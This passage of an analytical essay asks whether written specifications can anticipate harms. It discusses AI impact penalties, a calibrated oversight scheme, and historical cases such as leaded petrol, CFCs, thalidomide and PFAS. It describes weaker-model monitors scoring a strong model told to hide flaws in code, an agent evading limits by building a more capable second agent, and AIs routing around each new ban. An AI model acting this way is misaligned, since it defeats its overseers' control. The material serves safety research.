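These were demonstrations more than tests of usefulness. The agents that planned ahead had perfect models of their surroundings, and the researchers had built each room to contain one known side effect.

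*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. An agent earns points for making or removing certain patterns. The fragile green patterns scattered around it don't affect its score. At the end, the researchers measure how far the green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent. Agents trained only on the score did well at their tasks but caused large side effects.

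About six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The results varied by task. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the agent earned 11 percent more reward than an agent with no penalty and caused 61 percent fewer side effects. On another, it caused 37 percent fewer side effects but earned less reward. On a third, it caused only a quarter fewer side effects, and a crude penalty for any changed cell did much better. Raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving.

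Turner and colleagues tested their agents in the same environments they trained them in, so the main results don't show much about how the agents would behave in new ones. The results are still encouraging, because the method had no information that green cells mattered. But the agents' task did not require them to change much. Lindner and colleagues point out that where ordinary actions have large and chaotic consequences, every action gets a high penalty. The agent then does nothing, unless someone lowers λ so far that the penalty fails to prevent real side effects.

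### A penalty with a guaranteed rate

Because λ is hard to choose, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let it change as the system learns from its mistakes. They also replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be anything that scores a proposed action, such as a smaller language model. To calculate the penalty for an action, they take the difference between each overseer's scores for that action and for a cautious default action, then add up the differences.

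After each decision, the method checks whether the chosen action caused a loss, ℓ, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the loss rate that people will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a decision that causes a full loss raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless decisions to offset one full loss, so the loss rate settles near 1 in 20.

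Overman and Bayati prove that after n decisions the average loss is at most

α + (K/η + 1)/n

where K is how far λ must rise from its starting value before the system always picks the default. If K is 3 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/n. After 100 decisions it adds 11 percentage points to the target, and after 1,100 it adds one. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In one experiment, a strong language model proposed three fixes for each of 300 software problems, sometimes under instructions to include a hidden flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the proposals. When the target rate for choosing flawed fixes was 5 percent, the method chose them 5.0 percent of the time, and when it was 20 percent, 17.0 percent of the time. The 5 percent target also roughly halved the share of chosen fixes that solved the problem, from 29.0 percent with no oversight to 14.3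 percent. Always taking the default solved 12.0 percent of the problems. Without oversight, however, 55 percent of the chosen fixes were flawed.

The guarantee requires someone to define the loss and observe it, and a default that never causes any. A harm that nobody recognises never enters ℓ, so λ doesn't rise, and the bound doesn't limit how often that harm occurs. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. The original penalties didn't guarantee a rate of harm but needed no list of harms, and adding that guarantee through calibration requires one.

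### From an agent's actions to a released artifact

The experimental evidence is narrow. Impact penalties reduced side effects in small simulated worlds, and a calibrated penalty kept a known kind of fault near a chosen rate. The software experiment came closest to judging artifacts because it chose between pieces of code, but its penalty measured disagreement between scores, not change in the world. None of these works tests the extrapolation to using an impact limit to approve a drug or a program for millions of computers.

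An AI whose every effect has to be small can't usefully tell anyone anything, so Armstrong and Levinstein consider leaving the content of its message out of R, the impact penalty. The penalty would still stop the AI from influencing the world by other routes, but they stress that it would not make the message safe. A design is a message, so an AI that obeyed this limit perfectly could still hand over a design for a poisonous drug.

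The limit therefore has to apply to the artifact itself, and the natural baseline is the world without it. In one way this is easier than for a robot, because people can nearly always decline to release a design, while a self-driving car can't safely stop steering on a bend. But simulating the world without a drug is as hard as simulating the world with it.

An impact measure also depends on whose options it counts, and attainable utility preservation counts the agent's own. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Armstrong had identified, in which an agent that may not increase its own abilities builds a second agent that has them. Any released artifact can open a similar loophole, because its effects come after the designer has finished acting. For artifacts, the formula would have to use the goals of the people they affect.

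Suppose a good vaccine raises the values of three goals that matter in a town from 10, 8 and 5 to 14, 12 and 10, because fewer people fall ill. The penalty is the total change, 13, divided by the total without the vaccine, 23, or about 0.57. That is more than three times the penalty for the damaging action in the earlier example, so a limit strict enough to stop that action would also stop the vaccine.

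Counting only losses solves this for the vaccine, which would then score 0. An ordinary vaccine has no off switch to disable, so the main reason for counting gains is weaker here. But if the vaccine seriously injures one child in a thousand, the town's children may still be better off on average, and a score based on that average stays at 0. To detect the injury, the measure would have to compare each child's prospects with and without the vaccine, which would make it a definition of harm. Lindner and colleagues similarly conclude that because an agent's impact may be bad, neutral or good, a measure of impact still needs some notion of value.

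Armstrong and Levinstein have a more ingenious answer, which they illustrate with stock market advice. They would compare a world where the AI's advice makes someone rich with a world where that person gets rich from a lucky tip. Since the wealth is the same in both, it doesn't count as impact, but anything else the AI has done does. For a vaccine, they would compare a world where it ends the epidemic with one where something else does. The benefits would cancel out, and any injuries from the vaccine might still count as impact. This method helps because people can usually describe the success they want much better than the harms they don't. It works only if the epidemic had a reasonable chance of ending without the vaccine. Otherwise the comparison is with a very strange world where nobody can say what is normal.

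A limit on each copy's impact also doesn't limit the total impact of many copies. Suppose each copy of the corrected disk cleaner adds a millionth of the hospital network's capacity to its morning traffic. Every copy would meet a limit of 1 percent per copy, but a million copies would fill the network. Comparing each new copy with the world just before its release, like the stepwise baseline, misses this total. The limit should instead apply to the difference between all the copies and none, which requires a forecast of how many people will install the program. Even then, a hundred different programs from a hundred publishers could each stay under the limit but together exceed it. Armstrong and Levinstein see the same danger in a series of low-impact AIs. They suggest a patch, but note that people tend to stop patching when they can't think of further problems, even though some may remain.

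A measure can miss delayed effects in the same way that it misses the vase on the belt. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the penalty for disabling the off switch was 1 when the measure compared a single step, but would have been 250 in a comparison with a real shutdown. An artifact's effects may be delayed for years. In the previous section's example, the poison from the tank's lining takes almost six years to make anyone ill, so a comparison that ends after one year shows no difference. Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures over all later steps, with each step counting a little less than the one before. If each month counts 1 percent less than the last, a harm that begins after 70 months and never ends still has about half the weight it would have if it began immediately. A measure can therefore give substantial weight to distant harm if the model predicts it.

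That condition brings back the problem of missing vocabulary. Relative reachability covers every state, but someone chose the variables that make up a state. On the small disk, the variables were the photographs and the cached page, so a program that sends the tax records to a stranger would score 0. The auxiliary goals have the same limit, because even goals chosen at random concern only files.

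The twenty billion questions would detect some harms better than others. An overloaded network would probably disturb at least one of billions of measurements, even if nobody had thought of hospitals, but a drug that kills one patient in 100,000 might disturb nothing measurable. Weighing changes by their physical size doesn't help either. Naiff and Goel relate an example of Armstrong's in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth's motion and shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would move far less mass. A measure that ranks the killing as the larger change has to include some information about what people care about.

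An impact limit is therefore most convincing against very large disruptions, the kind Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind. It is much weaker against small, specific harms and unhelpful when the artifact is meant to cause a large change.

### Persistence as a reason to restrict a chemical

Chemical regulators can take a simpler, related approach and limit one property, persistence, instead of scoring all change. Persistence is how long a substance lasts in the environment before it breaks down, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to reverse any harm it causes.

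Most chemical rules require evidence that a substance is toxic, but European Union law lets regulators classify a substance as being of very high concern without evidence of harm if it is both very persistent and very prone to build up in living things. In fresh water, "very persistent" means that the substance takes more than 60 days for half of it to break down. In 2019 the environmental chemist Ian Cousins and several colleagues argued that high persistence alone should be enough.

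The main argument for this view is that long-lasting substances build up and remain after a harm is discovered. Suppose a factory releases one tonne of a substance every year. If half of the substance breaks down each year, the amount in the environment levels off at about 1.4 tonnes. If half takes a thousand years to break down, there are about 49 tonnes after fifty years, and the amount is still rising almost as fast as at the start. Now suppose scientists discover a harm and the factory closes. Ten years later, 0.1 percent of the first substance remains, compared with more than 99 percent of the second. Whatever the harm is, more people will have been exposed to the second substance, and nobody can quickly undo the exposure or, in terms of relative reachability, get back to a state where the river is clean.

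The substances most often discussed are PFAS, a family of thousands of chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and many industrial processes. Some are known to be harmful, but scientists have studied only a small part of the family closely. Testing 10,000 substances at 100 a year would take a century. Restricting them one at a time also lets manufacturers switch to a closely related compound. After companies stopped using PFOA, a widely used PFAS, some replaced it with a compound that turned out to raise similar concerns.

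In 2023, authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU restrict the whole family. They put persistence first among their reasons, but they also cited evidence that some of the chemicals are toxic, so the proposal isn't a pure example of the principle.

Critics object that lasting a long time is not a harm, since sand and gold do too. Manufacturers make this point about fluoropolymers, such as the coating on non-stick pans, whose molecules they say are too large to enter living cells. Supporters of a broad restriction reply that making and disposing of these materials can release smaller PFAS. Both points may be true, in which case the dispute is about whether anyone can control a product's whole life well enough to rely on the safety of its finished form.

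Durability is also often why people want these substances. PFAS line surgical implants, seal aircraft fuel systems, and withstand the corrosive chemicals used to make computer chips. A strict rule would prohibit all of these uses, and a substitute that leaks or burns might do more damage. Under the European proposal's broad definition, even the antidepressant fluoxetine is a PFAS. The proposal exempts the active ingredients of medicines and gives many other uses extra time, generally five or twelve years beyond an initial eighteen months. Supporters of such exemptions want to keep uses that are essential to health or to the functioning of society and have no good alternative. Deciding which uses qualify takes judgement, mostly about benefits and substitutes, which people can investigate without knowing what harm a substance might do.

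The rule misses harms that happen quickly. A gas that kills within minutes and then breaks down would pass a test of persistence. Unless the rule also covers breakdown products, it could miss a substance that disappears within days but turns into something lasting. One modern refrigerant does this, forming trifluoroacetic acid in the atmosphere. Limiting persistence shortens the time during which an unforeseen harm can spread, but doesn't limit how severe the harm is.

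The closest equivalent for software would be an expiry date. A specification can require every copy of the disk cleaner to stop working after ninety days unless its owner renews it, and a proof can show that the program meets this requirement. If owners stopped renewing their copies, the surge on the hospitals' network would end within ninety days, even if nobody had worked out how the program caused it. Expiry would not restore any photographs that the original version had deleted.

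## Could the harms of past technologies have been foreseen?

Limits on change and persistence are meant for harms that nobody foresees, so their value depends on how common such harms are. If most harms of past technologies were impossible to foresee, no list could have included them. If people knew about the harms and ignored them, better lists and stronger institutions would have helped.

"Foreseeable" is a vague word, so it helps to sort harms into three groups. A harm was inconceivable if nobody at the time had a reason to connect it with the product. It was conceivable but untested if people knew that such products could cause that kind of harm, but nobody tested this one for it. It was known and disregarded if somebody had good evidence of the harm and the product stayed on sale anyway.

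The table gives the dates for four well-known cases.

| Product | On sale from | First warning of the harm | First broad restriction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1970s |
| CFC refrigerants | Early 1930s | 1974 | 1987 |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 |
| PFOA and PFOS, two widely used PFAS | About 1950 | 1961, inside one company | 2000 |

### Leaded petrol

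In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. It needed a cheap additive that worked in small amounts, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found one, tetraethyl lead. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that the company had other viable options. One was ethanol, but Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, say it would probably have been much less profitable. No law required the company to show that the fuel was safe for the public.

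Existing knowledge was enough to suspect that leaded gasoline would be harmful. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts that lead's effects on workers had been known since Roman times. In 1922, before the fuel went on sale, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Thomas Midgley, a GM engineer, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

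In 1924 the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead killed about a dozen of the workers who made it, and many others hallucinated or became paranoid. New York State banned leaded gasoline. General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that let the additive's manufacturer approve drafts of the report. The Bureau found no danger to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

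At a conference the Surgeon General called in 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The conference did not settle whether the fuel was safe, and a committee of seven experts urged the government to keep investigating, in conclusions published with the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Instead, according to Needleman and Gee, almost all the research for the next few decades came from the industry or from scientists it paid. By the mid-1970s, cars in the United States and Europe were releasing hundreds of thousands of tonnes of lead a year. Lead permanently damages children's intelligence and attention, even at levels that cause no obvious symptoms. The fuel was off the American market by 1986, but Algeria,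 the last country to sell it for cars, did not stop until 2021.

The harm from leaded gasoline was known and disregarded. In 1925 nobody had shown that the amount of lead in exhaust would hurt children, so Midgley could claim that the dose was too small. But anyone could have written the clause "does not spread a known poison through the streets", and people could have measured the dose. Henderson wanted no general sale until there was absolute proof that the public was in no danger. A rule requiring the supplier to provide that proof would have kept the fuel off the market, because General Motors had no data.

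### CFC refrigerants

Midgley next looked for a safer refrigerant. Home refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks could poison the household. The new fluid had to be stable, nonflammable and nontoxic, and boil at a suitable temperature. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) met these requirements very well. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley filled his lungs with one and used it to blow out a candle. This was a fair demonstration by the standards of the day, since it addressed the two known hazards of refrigerants, toxicity and flammability.

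CFCs are so stable that they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because a second reaction frees it each time to destroy another. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The warning that CFCs could destroy ozone came late. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) recounts that in the early 1970s, the chemist Paul Crutzen and others warned that nitrogen from human activities could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone, but they were not yet concerned with CFCs. In 1973 James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the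 mechanism by which chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone.

Governments took another 13 years to act together, although the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws conclusions from 14 case studies, reports that a satellite detected severe ozone loss but analysts set the readings aside as suspect. In 1985, British scientists found the hole over Antarctica more or less by accident. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and in March 1989 ministers meeting in Brussels accepted that production had to stop completely.

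The agency says that before 1974 nobody appreciated even the possibility of an ozone hole. But Joe Farman, who led the team that found it, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that society had "overlooked indications" of trouble. The two views are compatible. The agency notes that people knew from the start that CFCs were new, long-lasting and bound to spread everywhere. These facts implied that any problem would be global and slow to end, but not that a problem would occur. They could have justified limiting how long such chemicals persist, but they gave no reason to write a clause about ozone.

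In 1930, someone could have specified that CFCs "must not thin the ozone layer", because scientists had known about the layer since 1913. CFCs are therefore not quite an example of a harm that nobody had words for, although they are often used as one. But nobody had a reason to write that clause, because no known reaction connected refrigerators with ozone. A general clause, such as "must not cause cancer by any route", would have failed too, because every route that a chemist could have checked in 1930 was harmless.

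Leaded petrol and CFCs therefore belong in different groups, although the same chemist developed both within ten years and was similarly confident about each. An outsider could object to leaded petrol at once, using very old knowledge about lead. But four decades after CFCs were developed, one of the best-informed people in the world was measuring the gas itself and still saw no danger. Until the early 1970s, nobody could have been expected to think of the harm from CFCs and include it in a list.

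### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. West German law did not require companies to prove that a drug was safe. Its main selling point was that, unlike older sleeping pills, thalidomide was very hard to overdose on; mice had survived enormous doses. Mothers who had taken it gave birth to more than 10,000 children with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries, and many of the children died.

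By 1960, doctors were reporting nerve damage in adults taking thalidomide. In November 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told its manufacturer that he suspected the drug was causing birth defects, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. This was very fast compared with the other three cases, but the drug had already been on sale for four years.

Many doctors believed that the placenta protected a foetus from drugs, although there was already evidence against this. In 1941 the Australian eye doctor Norman Gregg had linked rubella in pregnancy to cataracts in babies, and in the early 1950s doctors reported malformations after pregnant women took the drug aminopterin. Some companies were already testing drugs on pregnant animals.

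The best evidence that the harm was conceivable comes from the United States, where companies had been required since 1938 to show that new drugs were safe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept sending it back as incomplete. By the spring of 1961, months before Lenz raised the alarm, she was asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She asked because pregnant women would take it and nobody had supplied any data, though she didn't know what it did to a foetus. The American company behind the application withdrew it in 1962, but had already given samples to doctors.

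Thalidomide's harm to fetuses was conceivable but untested, and a specification clause about pregnancy would have prompted a test. That test might not have prevented the disaster, because thalidomide seldom causes malformations in rats and mice, the usual test animals. Researchers showed in 1962 that it does cause them in some rabbits. A company that had tested only pregnant rats could have reported in good faith that it found no effect.

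### PFAS

3M began making PFOA and PFOS around 1950. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, and chemicals related to PFOS went into stain repellents and firefighting foam. Customers wanted products that repelled water and grease and survived heat. The United States had no general law on the safety of industrial chemicals until 1976, and that law let chemicals already in use stay on the market without new tests.

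In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that chemicals like PFOA enlarged the livers of rats, and advised handling them with great care. In 1975 two university researchers detected organic fluorine in ordinary blood-bank samples and asked 3M whether its products could be the source. 3M then found high levels in its own workers. In 1981, after 3M reported eye defects in the young of exposed rats, DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to PFOA. The public and most regulators knew almost nothing about these findings. In 1998 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency that PFOS, a related chemical, was widespread in people's blood, and in 2000 it announced that it would stop making it. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle charges that it had withheld information about PFOA. The World Health Organization's cancer agency now classifies PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans.

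How to classify the PFAS case depends on whose knowledge counts. *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes "societal ignorance", where nobody has the relevant information, from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has it but the decision-makers don't. For decades, the makers of PFOA and PFOS knew enough to worry, while regulators were institutionally ignorant. For the thousands of other PFAS that nobody has studied closely, harm is conceivable but untested.

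A longer list of prohibited harms would have helped with PFOA if regulators had written it and required the manufacturer to hand over its test results, but it would have done little if the manufacturer had written it. The list needed only an ordinary item, such as "does not build up in human blood", which a chemist in the 1970s could have checked.

### Two volumes of late lessons

Three of these four harms were conceivable when the product went on sale or soon afterwards. But four famous cases are a poor sample. The European Environment Agency has published two larger collections, in 2001 and 2013.

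The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the first volume say that some of the costly consequences "could not have been" foreseen, and that people clearly ignored warnings about others. Besides CFCs, *Twelve late lessons* names two surprises. Nobody expected the hormone drug DES to cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, or TBT, a chemical in ships' paint, to build up in top predators. It also gives BSE, or mad cow disease, as an example of societal ignorance, which brings the total to four of the fourteen cases. In most of the other ten, somebody had relevant knowledge well before the authorities acted decisively. This count is rough because the agency didn't sort its cases this way and some cases include several harms.

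Warnings about asbestos dust date from 1898, but the agency classes mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as unknown before 1959. Restricting asbestos in 1900 because of the known lung disease would also have prevented the mesotheliomas. An incomplete list can therefore still be useful, because a clause against one of a product's harms can protect people from the others. The agency found that obvious short-term effects came before the discovery of long-term ones for sulphur dioxide, radiation, benzene, asbestos, TBT and the industrial chemicals called PCBs. This was not the case for BSE or CFCs, so a lack of short-term harm is weak evidence of long-term safety.

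DES shows another way to avoid a harm without foreseeing it. Doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriages, but trials in 1953 had shown that it didn't work for certain groups of mothers. If regulators had acted on these results, they would have prevented some cancers in the daughters of women who took it, which no one had foreseen. A checker that requires real evidence for the wanted property may therefore reject some harmful products because that evidence is missing.

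In other cases, the wrong experts did the checking. MTBE replaced lead as a petrol additive, and specialists in engines and air pollution assessed it. They largely disregarded its effects on water, although people already knew that it lasted a long time and made water taste and smell bad. A broader hazard analysis would probably have caught this harm.

The second volume is more one-sided. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a summary of that volume, its nine histories of health hazards show more than enough evidence to have acted much earlier. The nine include leaded petrol, tobacco smoke, and mercury poisoning in Japan. In another, manufacturers used the solvent PCE to line water pipes in New England in the late 1960s and 1970s. It leached into the drinking water, but nobody discovered this until 1976. Doctors had once treated hookworm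 with PCE, so there was published evidence of side effects. But that evidence did not cover cancer or the other effects of small doses that worry people most today.

### Why the record flatters foresight

The European Environment Agency describes most of its cases as "false negatives", which it defines as instances where early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Because the cases were chosen partly for having early warnings, they can't show how often harms come with warnings. The case authors are also not neutral. In the introduction to the first volume, the agency acknowledges that most of them took part in the events they describe. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs.

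Warnings are also much easier to find afterwards. Someone who knows that CFCs destroyed ozone can search old journals for anything about chlorine or the stratosphere, while someone in 1930 would have had to pick out the important facts from everything chemists knew. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war and told some of them how it ended. Those people considered that ending more likely than the others did.

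Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in 1995 with a question closer to this one. Some participants were asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters of them thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Most of this group considered the city negligent. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency tried to reduce hindsight bias by asking its authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times". This may have helped, but people can't easily disregard an outcome they already know.

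Another problem is that technologies that turned out harmless rarely become case studies. Suppose companies introduce 1,000 new substances, and 20 of them turn out to do serious harm. People had warned about 16 of those 20, but also about 200 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies the 20 harmful ones will find that 80 percent of them came with a warning. An official at the time would have had warnings about 216 substances, of which only 16, or about 7 percent, turned out to be harmful.

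The historian's 80 percent is the share of serious harms that somebody could have written down, so it is the relevant figure for how complete a list can be. The official's 7 percent is relevant to how burdensome the list would be to use. 200 false alarms may be acceptable if a clause leads only to an easy test, but they would be a heavy burden if it leads to a ban.

The historical record omits harms that were foreseen and prevented, as when a company drops a chemical after animal tests show that it causes cancer. This omission makes foresight look worse than it is. The record also omits harms that nobody has noticed yet, and counting those would probably lower the percentage of harms that were foreseen.

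### False alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the only large review of false alarms in the two volumes, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that various authors had called needless regulation. They concluded that only four were. These included the 1976 American programme to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and a warning label on the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

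The definition of a false alarm is strict. The authorities must have acted on the suspected risk, and scientists must have at least 67 percent confidence that the risk was not real. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objects to this narrowness. The definition is reasonable for a study of government regulation, but someone writing a list of harms should also count unregulated scares as false alarms, because each would have added a useless clause.

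The 88 cases also come from books and articles by people who were mostly looking for overreactions, so they are not a representative sample of warnings. The study shows that critics of regulation chose many poor examples. It does not show what share of warnings prove correct, which nobody seems to have measured.

### New drugs after approval

Drug regulators provide better statistics, because researchers can follow every drug approved in a given period, including those that cause no trouble. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on one such study, published in the medical journal JAMA. Of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32 percent later had a safety problem serious enough for official action. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, there were 123 such actions: 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind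 on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

Other counts differ because they include different actions. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20 percent chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 69 percent of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, but it counts any new entry in the label's section on warnings and precautions. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and the manufacturers withdrew two for safety reasons.

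These figures show that even careful testing misses a lot, because drug companies test their products much more thoroughly than most manufacturers do. But they don't show that the harms were inconceivable. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind an approval include fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody in a trial of 1,000 will suffer the damage. Every drug company knows that drugs can damage the liver, so liver damage is already on its list, but the trial was too small to detect it.

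Neither JAMA's figures nor the later ones separate such cases from effects that nobody had thought to look for. Rare or slow versions of familiar harms probably explain many of the new warnings, but this is a guess. If it is right, larger trials and closer monitoring after approval would have helped these patients more than longer lists.

### Faults in written requirements

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents in which industrial control systems had failed. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the main cause of 15 of them (44 percent) was an inadequate specification. Changes after the system was running caused 20 percent, design and implementation 15 percent, operation and maintenance 15 percent, and installation 6 percent.

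This result comes from 34 incidents in a booklet first published in 1995 to teach engineers about avoidable mistakes. It doesn't show that requirements are the main source of danger everywhere, though it is often quoted as if it did. A specification may also be inadequate because a clause is wrong rather than missing. HSE's page for *Out of control* (2003) describes the incidents as showing that "obvious defects could have been prevented". That is probably fair for most of them, but hindsight can make defects seem more obvious than they were.

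A study of spacecraft software is less exposed to this bias because it started from errors found in testing rather than from accidents. In 1993 Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed 387 software errors that testers had found while preparing the Voyager and Galileo missions. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose mostly because the written requirements differed from what the system needed, or because people misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. Programmers who followed the documents could therefore have produced dangerous software.

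But the testers found these errors by running the software with the equipment around it. The missing requirements were conceivable in the sense that people recognised them as soon as the combined system misbehaved. Like the hazard searches described earlier, the study can count only errors that somebody found.

### What share a diligent list could have caught

None of these sources directly gives the share of harms that could have been foreseen. The agency's first volume suggests that somebody had relevant knowledge in about ten of fourteen cases, but its selection favours cases with warnings. HSE thought its incidents were preventable, but it chose them to make that point. The drug studies have the best samples but don't record whether anyone had thought of the harm. Together, these sources make it likely that more than half of the serious harms on record were of a kind people could have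 listed when the product was introduced, but they don't support a more exact figure.

A list would have prevented a smaller share of these harms than people could have foreseen. Someone has to turn each item into a test that works, which would have been hard when testing thalidomide on rats. Then someone has to act on the result, which nobody did for decades with leaded petrol. Mandatory certificates could help with the failure to act, because a product without a valid proof stays off the market even if its maker is rich and confident. They would help less with testing, since a proof can rest on a mistaken belief about what a substance does.

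Counting harms also gives each one the same weight, but the inconceivable ones may be among the largest. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that acting against CFCs from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. A list that included nine harms out of ten but omitted one this large could still fail to prevent most of the damage.

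People added ozone loss from CFCs to the list of harms in time. The loss was gradual enough for scientists to discover the mechanism, find the hole and persuade governments before the worst happened. Farman attributed this to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen said that if industry had happened to build its refrigerants around bromine, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough chemistry to work out why.

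## Does optimization seek out the harms a specification omits?

Most harms in the historical record came from designs that people picked from a small number of candidates. An AI system may compare millions of designs and return the one that scores best. If a design's score is unrelated to an unlisted harm, the winning design should be about as likely to cause that harm as any other design that meets the specification. But if the features that raise the score also cause the harm, comparing more designs makes the harm more likely.

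Suppose the designs' scores and their amounts of some unlisted harm both follow a bell curve, and a design is disastrous if its harm is more than four standard deviations above the average. About 1 design in 30,000 is then disastrous. If score and harm are unrelated, the best-scoring of a million designs has the same 1 in 30,000 chance of being disastrous. If their correlation is only 0.2, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, compared with roughly 1 in 10,000 for the best of ten designs. With a correlation of −0.2, searching would make a disaster less likely. The effect of optimization therefore depends largely on whether the features that raise a design's score also tend to cause harm, which varies between artifacts.

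Optimization favors an omitted harm in the case of the original disk-cleaning program, which is the deletion of people's photographs. Deleting the largest folders first is the quickest way to free 20 GB, and photograph collections are large.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky argued that forbidding a harm after people notice it may achieve less than they expect. The entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other subjects, describes a system that ranks option X highest. People add a penalty P that they think covers everything bad about X. The system's next choice may be X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. The entry's example is an AI meant to make people happy, which goes through several rounds of problems and attempted fixes.

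The same could happen with an AI that ranks disk-cleaning programs by how fast they free space. If the top-ranked program deletes photographs and the owner forbids that, the AI proposes one that deletes home videos, which are also large. The owner then forbids deleting any personal file, and the next program shrinks every photograph to a thumbnail. When the owner forbids reducing the quality of files, the next program moves the photographs to a website where anyone can see them. Each ban works as written, but each new program still targets personal files because they take up most of the disk, which is also why the first program ranked highest.

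The frame condition from earlier would have blocked all four programs at once, so patching can come to an end in a closed world. Nobody has a clause that broad for an open world, so the author has to forbid harms as people discover them.

The argument also assumes that the next-best option is harmful. If the cache were as large as the photograph folder, the first ban alone might have produced a good program. Arbital presents the nearest unblocked strategy as a problem people should expect, but does not prove that every ban fails.

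### Goodhart's law

A better-known version of this worry is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, test scores are a worse measure of what children know if their teachers drill them only for the test.

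In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. First, a high score may be due to luck. The drug that does best in a small trial probably benefited from chance and will do worse in a larger one. Second, a relationship may hold only in the usual range. A computer with more free disk space generally works better, but the disk with the most free space is empty. Third, someone may raise the measure without affecting what it used to indicate. A fast start is a sign of a healthy disk, but skipping the disk check also makes the computer start faster. Fourth, someone with different aims may exploit the measure, as an untrusted designer could.

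Each of these mechanisms can make a high-scoring design worse than it looks, but they don't show that a search must make things worse than before. A theorem gives conditions under which a search does make things worse.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

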